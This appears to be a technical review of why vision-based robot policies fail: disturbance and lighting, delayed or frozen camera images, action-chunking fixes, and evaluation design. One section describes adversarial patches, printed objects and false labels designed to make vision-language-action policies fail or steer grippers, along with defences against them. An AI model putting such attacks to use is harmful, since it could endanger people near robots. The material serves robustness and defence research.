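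Under strong disturbance, the policy with colour images fell almost four times as often as the depth-only policy. The way falls were counted explains this difference better than the camera's sensitivity to lighting, which Yao and colleagues suggest may be responsible for the colour policy's rise in falls. A run ends when a foot touches a hazard, which happened to the depth-only policy in nine runs out of ten, often before it could fall. Among the runs that did not end this way, about 31 per cent ended in a fall for the depth-only policy and 29 per cent for the policy with colour images. These shares are rough, but they give no sign that colour images made falls more likely.

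The teacher also fell about ten times as often under strong disturbance, although its maps stayed perfect. The pushes, the slippery floor, the changed weight and the noisy proprioception must therefore have caused some of the falls. Since the researchers scaled all the disturbances together, their results don't show how many falls the degraded images caused.

Longer simulated routes through indoor scenes give better evidence that missing visual information causes falls. Stepping in a puddle didn't end these runs. Across four settings, the robot fell in 20 to 25 per cent of runs without colour images and in 11 to 16 per cent with them. The real risk may be higher, because the simulator doesn't yet make wet floors slippery.

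On these routes, a robot can also drift when its cameras work and each of its steps is sensible. It steps aside or turns to avoid a hazard, and the program that plans the route doesn't detect that it has moved off the line. With a correction for this, success rose from 19.5 to 29.8 per cent and collisions fell from 35.9 to 12.3 per cent.

On the physical robot, the policy with colour images completed eight of 15 trials without touching anything or leaving the corridor, and it never fell. The depth-only policy completed none. A third policy, which had no vision and followed speed commands from a human expert, completed one. The expert could see the hazards and steer the robot but could not place its feet, and the robot left the corridor in the other 14 trials. Shining a 2,000-lumen torch lowered the clean success rate of the policy with colour images from 60 to 40 per cent. That is a difference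 of one run if there were five trials, as in the other physical tests.

### Falls on stage

On 11 November 2025, the Russian humanoid Aidol fell seconds into its debut at a technology event in Moscow. Meduza's *Russia’s AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025) reports that the hall was dark and that Vladimir Vitukhin, the head of the company that built the robot, blamed its stereo cameras, which he said were sensitive to lighting. He was less certain when he spoke to the Russian outlet RBK, saying that the cause could have been poor lighting or a malfunction, according to Euronews' *Russia’s first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025).

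The explanation is possible, because stereo cameras measure depth by matching details between two images and struggle when part of an image is too dark. If the controller then wrongly detects a hole or step in a flat stage, the robot may misplace its foot. A robot that depends on its camera for balance could also fall in the dark, as the camera-only version of NAO did. But a robot doesn't need to see a flat floor to walk on it, and the company hasn't revealed which AI system Aidol uses.

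Aidol's fall has other plausible causes besides the lighting. Meduza reports that the robot lost its balance while trying to wave, and that the head of a Russian technology association had warned earlier that the developers had invested little in its walking. Raising an arm shifts the body's weight, and a balance controller has to counter that shift in any light. In January 2026, Xpeng's humanoid Iron also fell as it lifted an arm, on a stage in a Shenzhen shopping mall (Ngo (2026), in *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*). The similarity doesn't prove that the two falls had the same cause, but it makes the wave at least as plausible an explanation as the lighting.

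Qualcomm gave a different reason when a humanoid built on its hardware fell at the Computex trade fair in 2026. According to InternetUA's *Фіаско у прямому ефірі* (2026), the company said that communication with the robot had failed and that the robot had lowered itself to its knees in response, as designed.

The company could easily test Vitukhin's claim by putting Aidol in a harness and repeating the walk and the wave several times in the dark and several times with the lights on. It could then publish the depth images and the balance controller's commands. Aidol returned to the stage later that day and stayed on its feet, but only with help.

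## What happens when images arrive late or freeze?

A robot that acts on late images reaches for where objects used to be, and its corrections can come so late that it starts to swing back and forth. Recent methods let robot arms keep working while a policy takes a few hundred milliseconds to compute its next movements. A frozen image is a harder problem. In simulation, it makes arm policies fail more often and more violently than a black image does.

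### How far off is an old image?

Suppose a robot has to pick a parcel off a conveyor belt that moves at 0.3 metres a second. If every image is 200 milliseconds old, the parcel is always further along the belt than the image shows, by

$$0.3\ \text{m/s}\times 0.2\ \text{s}=0.06\ \text{m}$$

A gripper with one centimetre of clearance on each side would miss an object that has moved six centimetres since the image was taken. But if the delay is constant, so is the error, and an engineer can correct it by aiming six centimetres ahead.

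A variable delay is harder to correct. If it ranges from 50 to 200 milliseconds, the error ranges from 1.5 to 6 centimetres, and correcting for the middle of that range still leaves an error of up to 2.25 centimetres. When a frame is dropped, the policy keeps using the previous image. At 30 images a second, each dropped frame adds 33 milliseconds of delay and another centimetre of error. If the image freezes, the error keeps growing and reaches 60 centimetres after two seconds.

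Variable delay also makes movement rougher. In *JitterVLA*, Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026) sent identical commands to a simulated mass and measured its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Fixed delays of 0, 200 and 400 milliseconds all produced a near-peak jerk of about 534 metres per second cubed, while a 200-millisecond spread in the delay raised it to 623. Because the commands were fixed in advance, this test couldn't show how a constant delay affects a controller that responds to its own errors.

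### Why late corrections cause oscillation

Every feedback loop has a crossover frequency, the frequency of wobble at which the controller's response is exactly as large as the error. If that response also comes half a cycle (180 degrees) too late, it reproduces the wobble instead of cancelling it, and the wobble never dies out. For a loop that crosses over at $f=1$ Hz, a delay $T$ of 100 milliseconds uses up

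$$360^\circ \times f\,T = 360^\circ\times 1\times 0.1 = 36^\circ$$

The motors and the arm's inertia use up some of the 180 degrees. If 60 degrees are left, the delay reduces them to 24, and the arm swings several times before it settles. A delay of 200 milliseconds takes 72 degrees, more than the 60 available, so the swings grow. A slower loop that crosses over at 0.3 Hz would lose only about 22 degrees to the same delay, but would correct errors more slowly. Nerve delays also limit how stiffly people can hold themselves upright.

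### Committing to a chunk of actions

Large policies add their own delay because they take time to compute. Action chunking, in which a policy outputs a short sequence of actions from one image, hides part of this delay. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that computes 50 actions at a time, enough for one second, and had the robot execute about half of them before switching to a new chunk.

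Following each chunk of actions for longer makes the robot's movement consistent but slows its reactions. Switching chunks more often lets it react sooner, but successive chunks may not fit together. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, switching halfway jerks the arm.

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the robot's slowest possible reaction time. Let a chunk take time $L$ to compute and $D$ to execute. If the robot stands still while it computes, and something changes just after the camera takes an image, the robot has to finish that computation, execute the whole chunk and compute another before it can respond. This takes $D+2L$. With $D=500$ and $L=29$ milliseconds, that is about 560 milliseconds, during which the parcel travels 17 centimetres. If the policy computes continuously while the robot moves, the worst case falls to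 $2L$, or about 59 milliseconds.

If the arm keeps moving while the policy computes the next chunk of actions, it is no longer where it was in the camera image when the chunk is ready. *Homeward* (2026), which tests a way of restoring the view from a displaced camera, compared pausing the arm with letting it move during a 250-millisecond delay in simulation. When the arm paused, the success rates of three policies with restored images changed by between −3.3 and +0.3 percentage points, even though the camera kept drifting. When the arm kept moving and acted on old observations, success rates fell by 38 to 70 points for policies with restored images and by 15 to 48 points for unmodified policies.

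According to the paper, the new chunk repeats movement the arm has already made. If the actions are small steps from the hand's current position, a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second should therefore overshoot by about five centimetres.

Pausing works only if the scene stays still during the pause. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a policy that paused failed to grasp targets on a moving conveyor. A policy that kept moving and simply switched to each new chunk of actions sorted all 50 items with a delay of 100 milliseconds and 40 of 50 with a delay of 400 milliseconds.

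### Real-time chunking and VLASH

Real-time chunking, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, makes each new chunk continue smoothly from the old one. If computing a new chunk takes 120 milliseconds and the arm executes 50 actions a second, it will execute six more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method keeps those six as the start of the new chunk and generates the rest to fit them, much as image-editing software fills in a missing part of a photograph. It also pulls the actions after those six towards the old plan, with a weaker pull on later actions. The old chunk has to last until the new one is ready, so with 50-action chunks the method can handle at most half a second of delay.

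Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The system already had a delay of roughly 110 to 140 milliseconds, and they added another 100 or 200. They ran ten trials for each task and setting and measured how much of the task the robot completed per unit of time. The added delay didn't lower this measure with real-time chunking, but a robot that paused between chunks slowed steadily as the delay grew. A third approach, averaging overlapping chunks, made the arms oscillate so strongly under added delay that they triggered the safety stop. Late feedback may have contributed, but averaging two incompatible plans can also make an arm shake.

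A later version of real-time chunking moves the handling of delays into training. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated random delays of up to 200 milliseconds during training and gave the network the actions the robot was already committed to. This reduced the delay on the physical robot from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The robot built boxes and made espresso about as well and as fast as with the original method. In simulation, the new version did better than the original at delays of two or more control steps.

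VLASH instead corrects the policy's information about the robot. It adds the actions the arm is about to execute to the arm's current state $s_t$:

$$s_{t+\Delta}=s_t+a_t+a_{t+1}+\dots+a_{t+\Delta-1}$$

where $\Delta$ is the delay in control steps. The policy receives this future state with the current image, so it plans from where the arm will be. VLAs tend to make little use of the robot's state, so Tang and colleagues also trained the policy on images paired with states and actions from slightly later moments.

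In 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, VLASH succeeded in 81.7 per cent of runs with a delay of four steps. Switching chunks without any correction succeeded in 51.2 per cent. On LIBERO, where little moves except the robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 96.8 per cent without delay and 94.6 per cent with VLASH and a three-step delay. The difference between methods was largest in two games with a physical robot:

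| Method | Table-tennis serves returned | Average whack-a-mole score |
|---|---|---|
| Pause between chunks | 0 of 20 | 3.2 |
| Switch without correction | 0 of 20 | 8.6 |
| Real-time chunking | 0 of 20 | 11.0 |
| VLASH | 11 of 20 | 28.8 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the poor results of real-time chunking to its extra computation, which raises the worst-case reaction time from 59 to 99 milliseconds on one graphics card. Another reason may be that the method pulls each new chunk towards the old plan, which keeps the arm steady but is a disadvantage when the plan has to change. *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time VLAs has concentrated on smooth joins between chunks and often overlooked how quickly the robot reacts.

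VLASH updates only the robot's own state, so the image still shows the ball's old position. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that adjusts every action using the newest image. In simulation, its success rate was 23 percentage points higher than that of real-time chunking on the 12 dynamic tasks and seven points higher on one group of LIBERO tasks.

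### Slow computation and slow cameras

All these experiments delay the computation rather than the camera. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explicitly excludes camera delay from its definition of delay. Slow computation makes the image and the joint readings equally old, but with a slow camera the controller receives an old image alongside current joint readings, so the two indicate different hand positions.

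*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the pairing of late images with newer joint positions in simulation. The late images lowered the success rate of $\pi_0$ from 92.6 to 76.2 per cent. Shifting each late image to match the hand's calculated position, and checking the resulting actions before the robot executed them, raised it to 86.0 per cent. A policy trained with VLASH might tolerate a late camera better, since its training includes the same pairing.

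A controller that tolerates slow computation may still fail under other delays. *RAPAC-DP* (2026) added a 450-millisecond delay before actions were executed in three physical pick-and-place tasks. Real-time chunking succeeded in 28.9 per cent of runs, compared with 60.0 per cent for a policy trained for such delays.

An average success rate can also hide the effect of a delay. In *RoboDyna* (2026), computation delays of 109 to 236 milliseconds changed which runs succeeded more than they changed the number of successes. A late action can miss a moving object in one run and happen to reach it in another.

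### Why a frozen image is worse than a black one

Software can detect a black image, which contains no information about the scene, by its brightness. This does not work for a frozen image, which is sharp and well lit and shows a scene in which nothing has moved.

A policy that sets the hand's speed by the distance left to the target can overshoot when the image freezes, because the distance shown stops shrinking. Suppose the speed in centimetres per second equals the distance shown in centimetres. With live images, the hand slows down as it approaches. If the image freezes when the target is 20 centimetres away, the hand continues at 20 centimetres a second, reaches the target after one second and is 40 centimetres past it after three.

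In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern over time when they disabled one of a simulated arm's two cameras. With the wrist camera frozen, the movement commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as normal ones for the first second, but between 2.5 and four seconds the two directions were unrelated. A black image could change the commands' direction immediately.

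Blacking out the external camera left $\pi_{0.5}$ with a success rate of 28.9 per cent and GR00T with 51.6 per cent. Freezing it left both below ten. These are the results on one group of tasks, in per cent of runs, when the wrist camera failed from the start:

| Outcome | $\pi_{0.5}$, black | $\pi_{0.5}$, frozen | GR00T, black | GR00T, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
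| Sustained force above 100 newtons | 0.0 | 36.0 | 3.3 | 28.0 |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0 | 38.0 | 3.3 | 82.0 |

The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 69.3 per cent of runs, compared with 6.7 per cent when the external camera froze at that point. A held object stays in the same place in the wrist view, so the frozen image probably remains roughly correct.

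On a physical arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ put a block in a bowl in all ten trials with working cameras, in nine of ten with the external camera blacked out, and in five of ten with that camera frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera was blacked out or frozen. The conditions rank in the same order as in simulation, but ten trials per condition are too few to be sure that freezing the external camera is worse than blacking it out.

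Suh and colleagues also trained $\pi_{0.5}$ with one camera blacked out in a fifth of its examples. The training included no frozen images, but it still raised success from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent when the external camera froze and from zero to 30.0 per cent when the wrist camera froze.

Another remedy is to detect the fault and stop the robot. An unchanging image can also mean that the robot is standing still, so Yu and colleagues compare the image with the robot's motion. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is out of date. Their system stopped the simulated arm safely in every trial with frozen images.

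### Walking on 30 images a second

Stopping is less safe for a robot in the middle of a stride, so its controller has to keep acting between images. Many walking policies run 50 times a second, while their depth cameras deliver 30 images a second. Each control step uses fresh proprioception and the newest image available. If the policy and camera start together, the images used in the first five steps are 0, 20, 7, 27 and 13 milliseconds old, plus the time each image takes to reach the policy. A robot walking at one metre a second moves 2.7 centimetres in 27 milliseconds.

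*TACT-ful* (2026) gives its policy four recent frames at every step. In *CAP* (2026), one network processes the depth images at 10 Hz and the policy uses its latest output at 50 Hz, so leg control doesn't have to wait for the vision network.

Engineers prepare policies for delays by varying the delay during simulated training, so the policy has to learn movements that work across a range of delays. *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization* (2021) applied this technique to four-legged robots. *SLIM* (2025) measured a camera delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds on its robot and trained with delays of 30 to 50 milliseconds. *CReF* (2026) instead makes the delay constant by using the camera's timestamps to select a frame that is 20 milliseconds old.

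Some evidence from a physical robot suggests that training for the camera's timing helps. In *DPL* (2025), fine-tuning a humanoid's policy to the rate and delay of its depth images cut its stumbles on a flight of ten steps from eight to four. Those numbers are small, and the stumbles before fine-tuning came partly from spatial errors in the images.

Even a delay of one control step can matter. Lyu and colleagues delayed the depth images of their simulated humanoid by 20 milliseconds and compared the full policy with one trained without the prediction tasks. These are the success rates in per cent:

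| Terrain | Full policy | Without prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 91.2 | 84.3 |
| Stairs down | 98.7 | 61.0 |
| High platform | 95.4 | 67.3 |
| Gap | 96.8 | 19.4 |
| Stepping stones | 88.6 | 0 |

With normal images, the policy without prediction crossed 85 per cent of slightly easier stepping stones and 57 per cent of harder ones. At one metre a second, a 20-millisecond delay shifts the terrain by only two centimetres, and the stones are at least 25 centimetres wide, so the shift alone can't easily explain why every run failed. The policy may have learned to depend on the simulator's exact timing.

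That policy also did worse on stairs and platforms with the 20-millisecond delay than with a frozen image. Walking by touch may be easier when the image never changes than when it keeps changing slightly too late. Nobody has tested the physical robot with either fault.

A robot's gait also affects how much delay it can tolerate. *LoComposition* (2026) added a 20-millisecond delay between the policy and the motors of a simulated four-legged robot. With a bouncy gait that left all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, the error in the robot's speed nearly tripled, and in one example it tipped over after five seconds. With a steadier gait that always kept at least one foot on the ground, the error rose by about a third and the robot kept trotting.

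## Can an object or pattern be designed to make a robot fail?

In simulation, a computed pattern that covers about 5 per cent of the camera image can make a robot arm's policy fail nearly every task, and some patterns also disrupt policies that were not used to design them. There is much less evidence from physical robots, but in one set of trials specially coloured objects made a gripper move towards them at least half the time.

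Unlike dirt on a lens, an adversarial input comes from a search for the image change that most alters the policy's actions. If $\delta$ is the pattern and $o\oplus\delta$ the camera image with the pattern in it, the search looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_o\big[\text{distance}\big(\pi(o\oplus\delta),\,\pi(o)\big)\big]$$

Averaging over many images favours a pattern that works in many situations. To make the robot take a specific action, the attacker instead searches for the pattern that brings the robot's output closest to that action.

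A simple model shows why a pattern found by searching can disturb a controller much more than random noise. Suppose one motor command is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of equal size and random sign. If every value changes by $\epsilon$, up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the command typically shifts in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt n$. If every change pushes the command the same way, the shift is proportional to $\epsilon n$. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, so the designed change shifts the command about 87 times as far as the random one. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the model shows how a policy could tolerate noise and still be easy to attack.

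### What the attacker can change and what they know

Digital attacks alter the image data after the camera has recorded it, so the attacker needs access to the robot's software. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes almost invisible changes that cut the success rate to nearly zero on some groups of simulated tasks. A printed patch only has to be in view of the camera, but it has to work despite printing errors, changing light and different viewing angles. A three-dimensional object has to work under the same conditions from every side.

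An attacker with full access to a policy's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the action. Without that access, the attacker can send the policy images and observe its actions, or design a pattern on a similar public model and hope that it also works on the target. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) was an early comparison of four levels of access. In another early study, summarised in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), Taowen Wang and colleagues used small patches to reduce success by up to 100 per cent. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues gave the attacker only images from the start of a run, but their fixed patch still lowered success for the rest of it.

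### Misleading words

The benchmark *VLA-RISK* uses words instead of computed patterns. It overlays false labels on the image, such as "bottle" on a cup, or "open" on a drawer that the robot should close. It tested three models in 296 scenarios and 3,784 runs, all in simulators or recorded driving scenes. In simple tabletop tasks, false object labels lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 72.5 to 31.0 per cent, and false directions lowered it from 82.0 to 39.0 per cent. When the robot had to interpret an indirect request, the number of OpenVLA's successes fell by only 16 to 20 per cent. Trials with meaningless words of the same size would show how much of the damage comes from the labels' meaning and how much from covering part of the scene.

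*VLA-RISK* reports an average success rate of 38.9 per cent for attacks on images and 64.0 per cent for attacks on instructions, and concludes that instructions are the greater weakness. But the two figures measure different things: in the robot tasks, the image figure is the share of successes lost, while the instruction figure reflects how often the robot goes ahead with an impossible command, such as one about a "red blue cup". A policy that ignores its instructions would do badly on the instruction measure even if no wording could change what it does.

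### Patterns that transfer between models

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch designed using OpenVLA and tested on other models in simulation. The patch cut the success rate of one version of the related OpenVLA-OFT from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent. The success rate of $\pi_0$, which has a different architecture and training data, fell only from 92 to 86 per cent. Transfer between related models is plausible because a pattern that disturbs their shared visual features should affect both.

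Later work casts doubt on $\pi_0$'s apparent resistance. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a patch on a world action model called FastWAM. In simulation, they placed it as a 25-centimetre square under an object that the arm had to handle. These are success rates in per cent for one of their two designs, averaged over 400 runs:

| Policy | No patch | Random pattern under object | Designed pattern under object | Designed pattern at table centre |
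|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 78.3 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 | 81.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 | 74.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 | 50.5 |

$\pi_0$ did worst of all here. Liu and colleagues also rebuilt Lu and colleagues' method on FastWAM and put the resulting patch under the object, which left $\pi_0$ with a success rate of 49 per cent, compared with the original 86. Lu and colleagues had chosen positions where the patch wouldn't hide objects. The patch's position and size, and the model used to design it, probably explain much of the difference.

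Position can matter more than the pattern. For FastWAM, a random pattern under the object did more harm than the designed one at the centre of the table. Size matters too. When Lu and colleagues enlarged a patch from 3 to 10 per cent of the image, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from about 80 to 21 per cent. This test was simulated, and they call the setting "physical" only because they designed the patch on a model trained on recordings of real robots.

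### Why a moving wrist camera weakens a flat patch

A flat patch looks smaller and squashed from the side. At an angle $\phi$ from straight on, its visible area is multiplied by $\cos\phi$, so only about a quarter remains at 75 degrees. A stationary patch stays at one angle to an external camera, but its angle to a wrist camera changes as the arm moves. A solid object, unlike a flat patch, always has some surface facing the camera.

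*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulation. A small network had to use a wrist camera to guide a gripper to a soup can. The researchers computed a pattern for either the top of a thin block or the whole surface of a mustard bottle, and kept other conditions the same. The table separates undirected failure, in which the gripper merely misses its target, from directed failure, in which it goes to the attacker's object. The figures are percentages of 500 runs.

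| Viewing angle | Flat patch: missed target | Flat patch: went to patch | Bottle: missed target | Bottle: went to bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 77.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 | 78.0 |
| 40–50° | 56.6 | 31.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 70–90° | 44.2 | 10.6 | 56.6 | 34.2 |

The bottle also loses some of its effect at steep angles, but much less than the patch does. For both, directed failure declines faster than undirected failure, which would make sense if the pattern must be more clearly visible to steer the gripper than to disturb its motion.

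With a wrist camera, a pattern designed to attract the gripper was also the most effective at making it miss. It caused a miss in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for a pattern designed only to disrupt the policy. When the disruptive pattern made the gripper turn away, the object left the camera's view and the policy recovered, whereas a pattern that attracts the gripper stays in view. The disruptive pattern almost never drew the gripper to the bottle, so the bottle's shape alone can't explain the attraction.

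### How well can an attacker choose the failure?

The best physical evidence for directed failure comes from the same study. Lee and colleagues printed patterns for a cube and a cylinder and tested them with a Fetch robot, running 30 trials for each object in each of two settings. The gripper came within ten centimetres of the attacker's object in 50 to 73 per cent of trials and missed its real target in 60 to 77 per cent. When the lighting kept changing, it went to the attacker's object in only about a third of trials. The robot used a small network trained for one reaching task, so these results don't show that an object could steer a large VLA as precisely.

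Attacks on VLAs have aimed for simpler behaviour. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures but cause the arm to freeze. In simulation, OpenVLA did what the attacker wanted on 82.0 per cent of steps when the researchers had access to its weights and 67.3 per cent when they could only observe its actions, compared with 25.0 per cent without a patch. An ordinary picture would have been a fairer comparison, since adding one raised the failure rate from 23.5 to 39.5 per cent.

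Han and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a physical Franka arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop, but a demonstration on one task doesn't show how reliably the patch works.

An attacker may also be able to choose which part of a task fails. Liu and colleagues moved their patch under the second object in six simulated two-object tasks. Seven of 300 runs succeeded, and in 90 per cent of the failures the robot had handled the first object correctly. But they didn't repeat this test with a random pattern, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the patch's design.

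Physical tests provide somewhat broader support for undirected failure. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) reports that a physical arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a designed patch in view, but in only 5 of 20 with one. Lu and colleagues report failures in every trial of three physical tasks, though with only three repetitions.

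### The phantom arm

Many designed patches look a little like a robot arm. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, suggest this is because the vision encoder was trained on images that nearly all show an arm, and relies on the arm too much. Wang and colleagues found that some patches produce features like those of the robot itself, as if a second arm had appeared.

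They then added an ordinary image of a second arm, with no computed pattern. OpenVLA's average success in simulation fell from 68 to 4 per cent, and $\pi_0$'s from 92 to 45. Robots working side by side might therefore disturb each other by accident. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provoked unsafe behaviour in up to 95.5 per cent of cases by searching for the right place to put ordinary objects.

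### Defences

Wang and colleagues use the phantom arm to detect attacks. Their program uses the joint sensors and the camera's known pose to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It compares this position with where the vision encoder's features indicate an arm. If the two don't match, the program masks the parts of the image responsible.

In simulation, the defence raised OpenVLA's average success under eight attacks from 5 per cent or less to between 60 and 65 per cent. Success on clean images stayed at 68 per cent. On the physical arm, the defence detected all 20 attacks, and the robot completed 16 of the tasks.

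They also tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to evade it. The better a patch avoided detection, the less harm it did, until it was no worse than random noise. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model, one group of tasks and variants of one attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could alter how the policy sees an object without affecting how it sees the arm. The defence tolerated changes in light and background, but a knocked camera would make the arm appear in an unexpected place and could presumably cause a false alarm.

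Simple image filters help much less. Han and colleagues' patches still made OpenVLA fail in 90 per cent of runs under the strongest image compression they tried, and in at least 98 per cent with added noise or fewer colour levels.

Xu and colleagues instead retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder to produce nearly the same features with and without a designed patch. These are average failure rates in per cent over four groups of simulated tasks:

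| Patch in the image | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Designed, Xu and colleagues' method | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| Designed, two earlier methods | 97.4 and 97.4 | 78.3 and 61.4 |

Retraining the encoder reduces performance on clean images only slightly, but it also gives little protection against the patches. It is unclear from the comparison whether the attacker redesigned the patches for the retrained encoder. If not, a well-informed attacker might succeed more often.

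### Does tolerance of noise predict tolerance of attacks?

A controller that withstands random patches can still fail when a patch is designed to disrupt it. The clearest evidence comes from the retrained encoder. Random patches barely affected it, but designed ones still made the robot fail in most runs. Similarly, on the group of tasks where a random patch did the least harm, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 5 per cent of runs with that patch and in 81 per cent with a designed one.

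A model's tolerance of blur, fog and similar faults is also a poor guide to how well it resists designed patches. In tests by Fei and colleagues, $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA-OFT coped about equally well with such faults. But $\pi_0$ failed less often than OpenVLA-OFT (46 against 65 per cent) with Xu and colleagues' patches, which were designed separately for each model and camera, and more often (74 against 50 per cent) with Liu and colleagues' patch under the object.

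A policy that often fails with random patches is sure to be vulnerable to designed ones, because the most harmful pattern of a given size, in a given place, must do at least as much damage as a random one. But tolerating random patches may not make a policy safe. LaWAM, for example, lost seven percentage points to Liu and colleagues' random pattern and 62 to their designed one.

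## How are failures found and predicted before a robot is put to use?

Researchers find most failures by changing one condition at a time and running the robot repeatedly from the same starting positions. Physical trials are slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers also try to predict failures from edited photographs, maps of known failures and generated video. These methods rank conditions by difficulty fairly well but predict failure rates less accurately.

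### Designing a test

A test is easiest to interpret if it changes only one factor. The tester can then increase the change in steps until performance breaks down. In the CamVLA experiments with moved cameras, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 63.3 per cent of runs with no movement, 39.3 per cent at ten degrees and 16.0 per cent at 15 degrees. A straight line between the last two points suggests that it loses half its successes at about 12 degrees. More trials at 11, 12 and 13 degrees would locate that limit better than more trials at five.

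Every test condition should use the same starting arrangements. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues had two policies fold a shirt five times from each of five starting arrangements. One policy succeeded in 72 per cent of runs and the other in 80 per cent. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had happened to get more of the easy arrangements, it would have looked much better than the other.

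Matched starts can also reveal unintended changes. One of the policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of these arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same four. If the reorganisation had made no difference, a result this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 times.

*Mulligan* (2026) cites this result as a reason to alternate between policies within one session, so that any change in the room affects them all. Testers can also hide from the operator which policy is running. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), the operator saw only an anonymous label and restored each layout from photographs. The researchers dropped five layouts they couldn't reproduce reliably.

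Matching conditions across several laboratories is harder still. *RoboArena* (2025) therefore has evaluators compare two policies in whatever scene they have, without knowing which is which. Many such comparisons can rank the policies, but they don't isolate the effect of any one disturbance.

A test should also include a robot that receives no images, to show how much the task depends on vision. Replaying a recorded walk reached 12 of the 15 goals on HumiAct's routes, so reaching a goal there is weak evidence that a policy uses its camera. *Let Humanoids Hike! Integrative Skill Development on Complex Trails* (2025) found that policies with poor vision did worse than a blind policy in some comparisons.

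### What an average success rate hides

People can disagree about what counts as success. Three researchers in Kress-Gazit's group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it back on the table. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. The group recommends writing detailed criteria before the test and having someone else apply them.

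An average success rate also may not show how far the robot got. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pancake task, one policy completed only 4 of 23 runs, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. It then failed to lift the pancake in 18 runs, so an engineer should look for the fault in that step.

A robot can also come close to failing but still succeed. To measure this, the group wrote rules that a computer can check, such as a minimum height for the hand while it touches a bowl. For each run, the computer calculates how far the robot was from breaking each rule. That margin may shrink as a disturbance grows, well before the success rate changes.

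Testers should also record the direction of each miss. If a gripper lands three centimetres to the left of its target in all ten runs, that suggests a constant error, such as a turned camera. If it lands three centimetres to the left in five runs and to the right in the other five, that suggests noise. The success rate and average distance are the same in both cases, but averaging the misses with left as negative and right as positive gives −3 centimetres in the first case and zero in the second.

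### What can 15 trials show?

A success rate from a few trials is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z=1.96$ for a 95 per cent interval. These are the intervals for three of the results on HumiAct's routes:

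| Walk | Goals reached | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumiAct, clean images | 14 of 15 | 70–99% |
| Replayed walk, no vision | 12 of 15 | 55–93% |
| HumiAct, grey images | 7 of 15 | 25–70% |

The intervals for HumiAct with clean images and with grey images barely meet, which supports the conclusion that grey images made it worse. The intervals for HumiAct with clean images and the blind walk overlap heavily, so these counts don't show that HumiAct with clean images reaches more goals than a blind walk. The intervals for the blind walk and HumiAct with grey images also overlap, but less. Overlap alone doesn't prove there is no difference, so a direct test is better.

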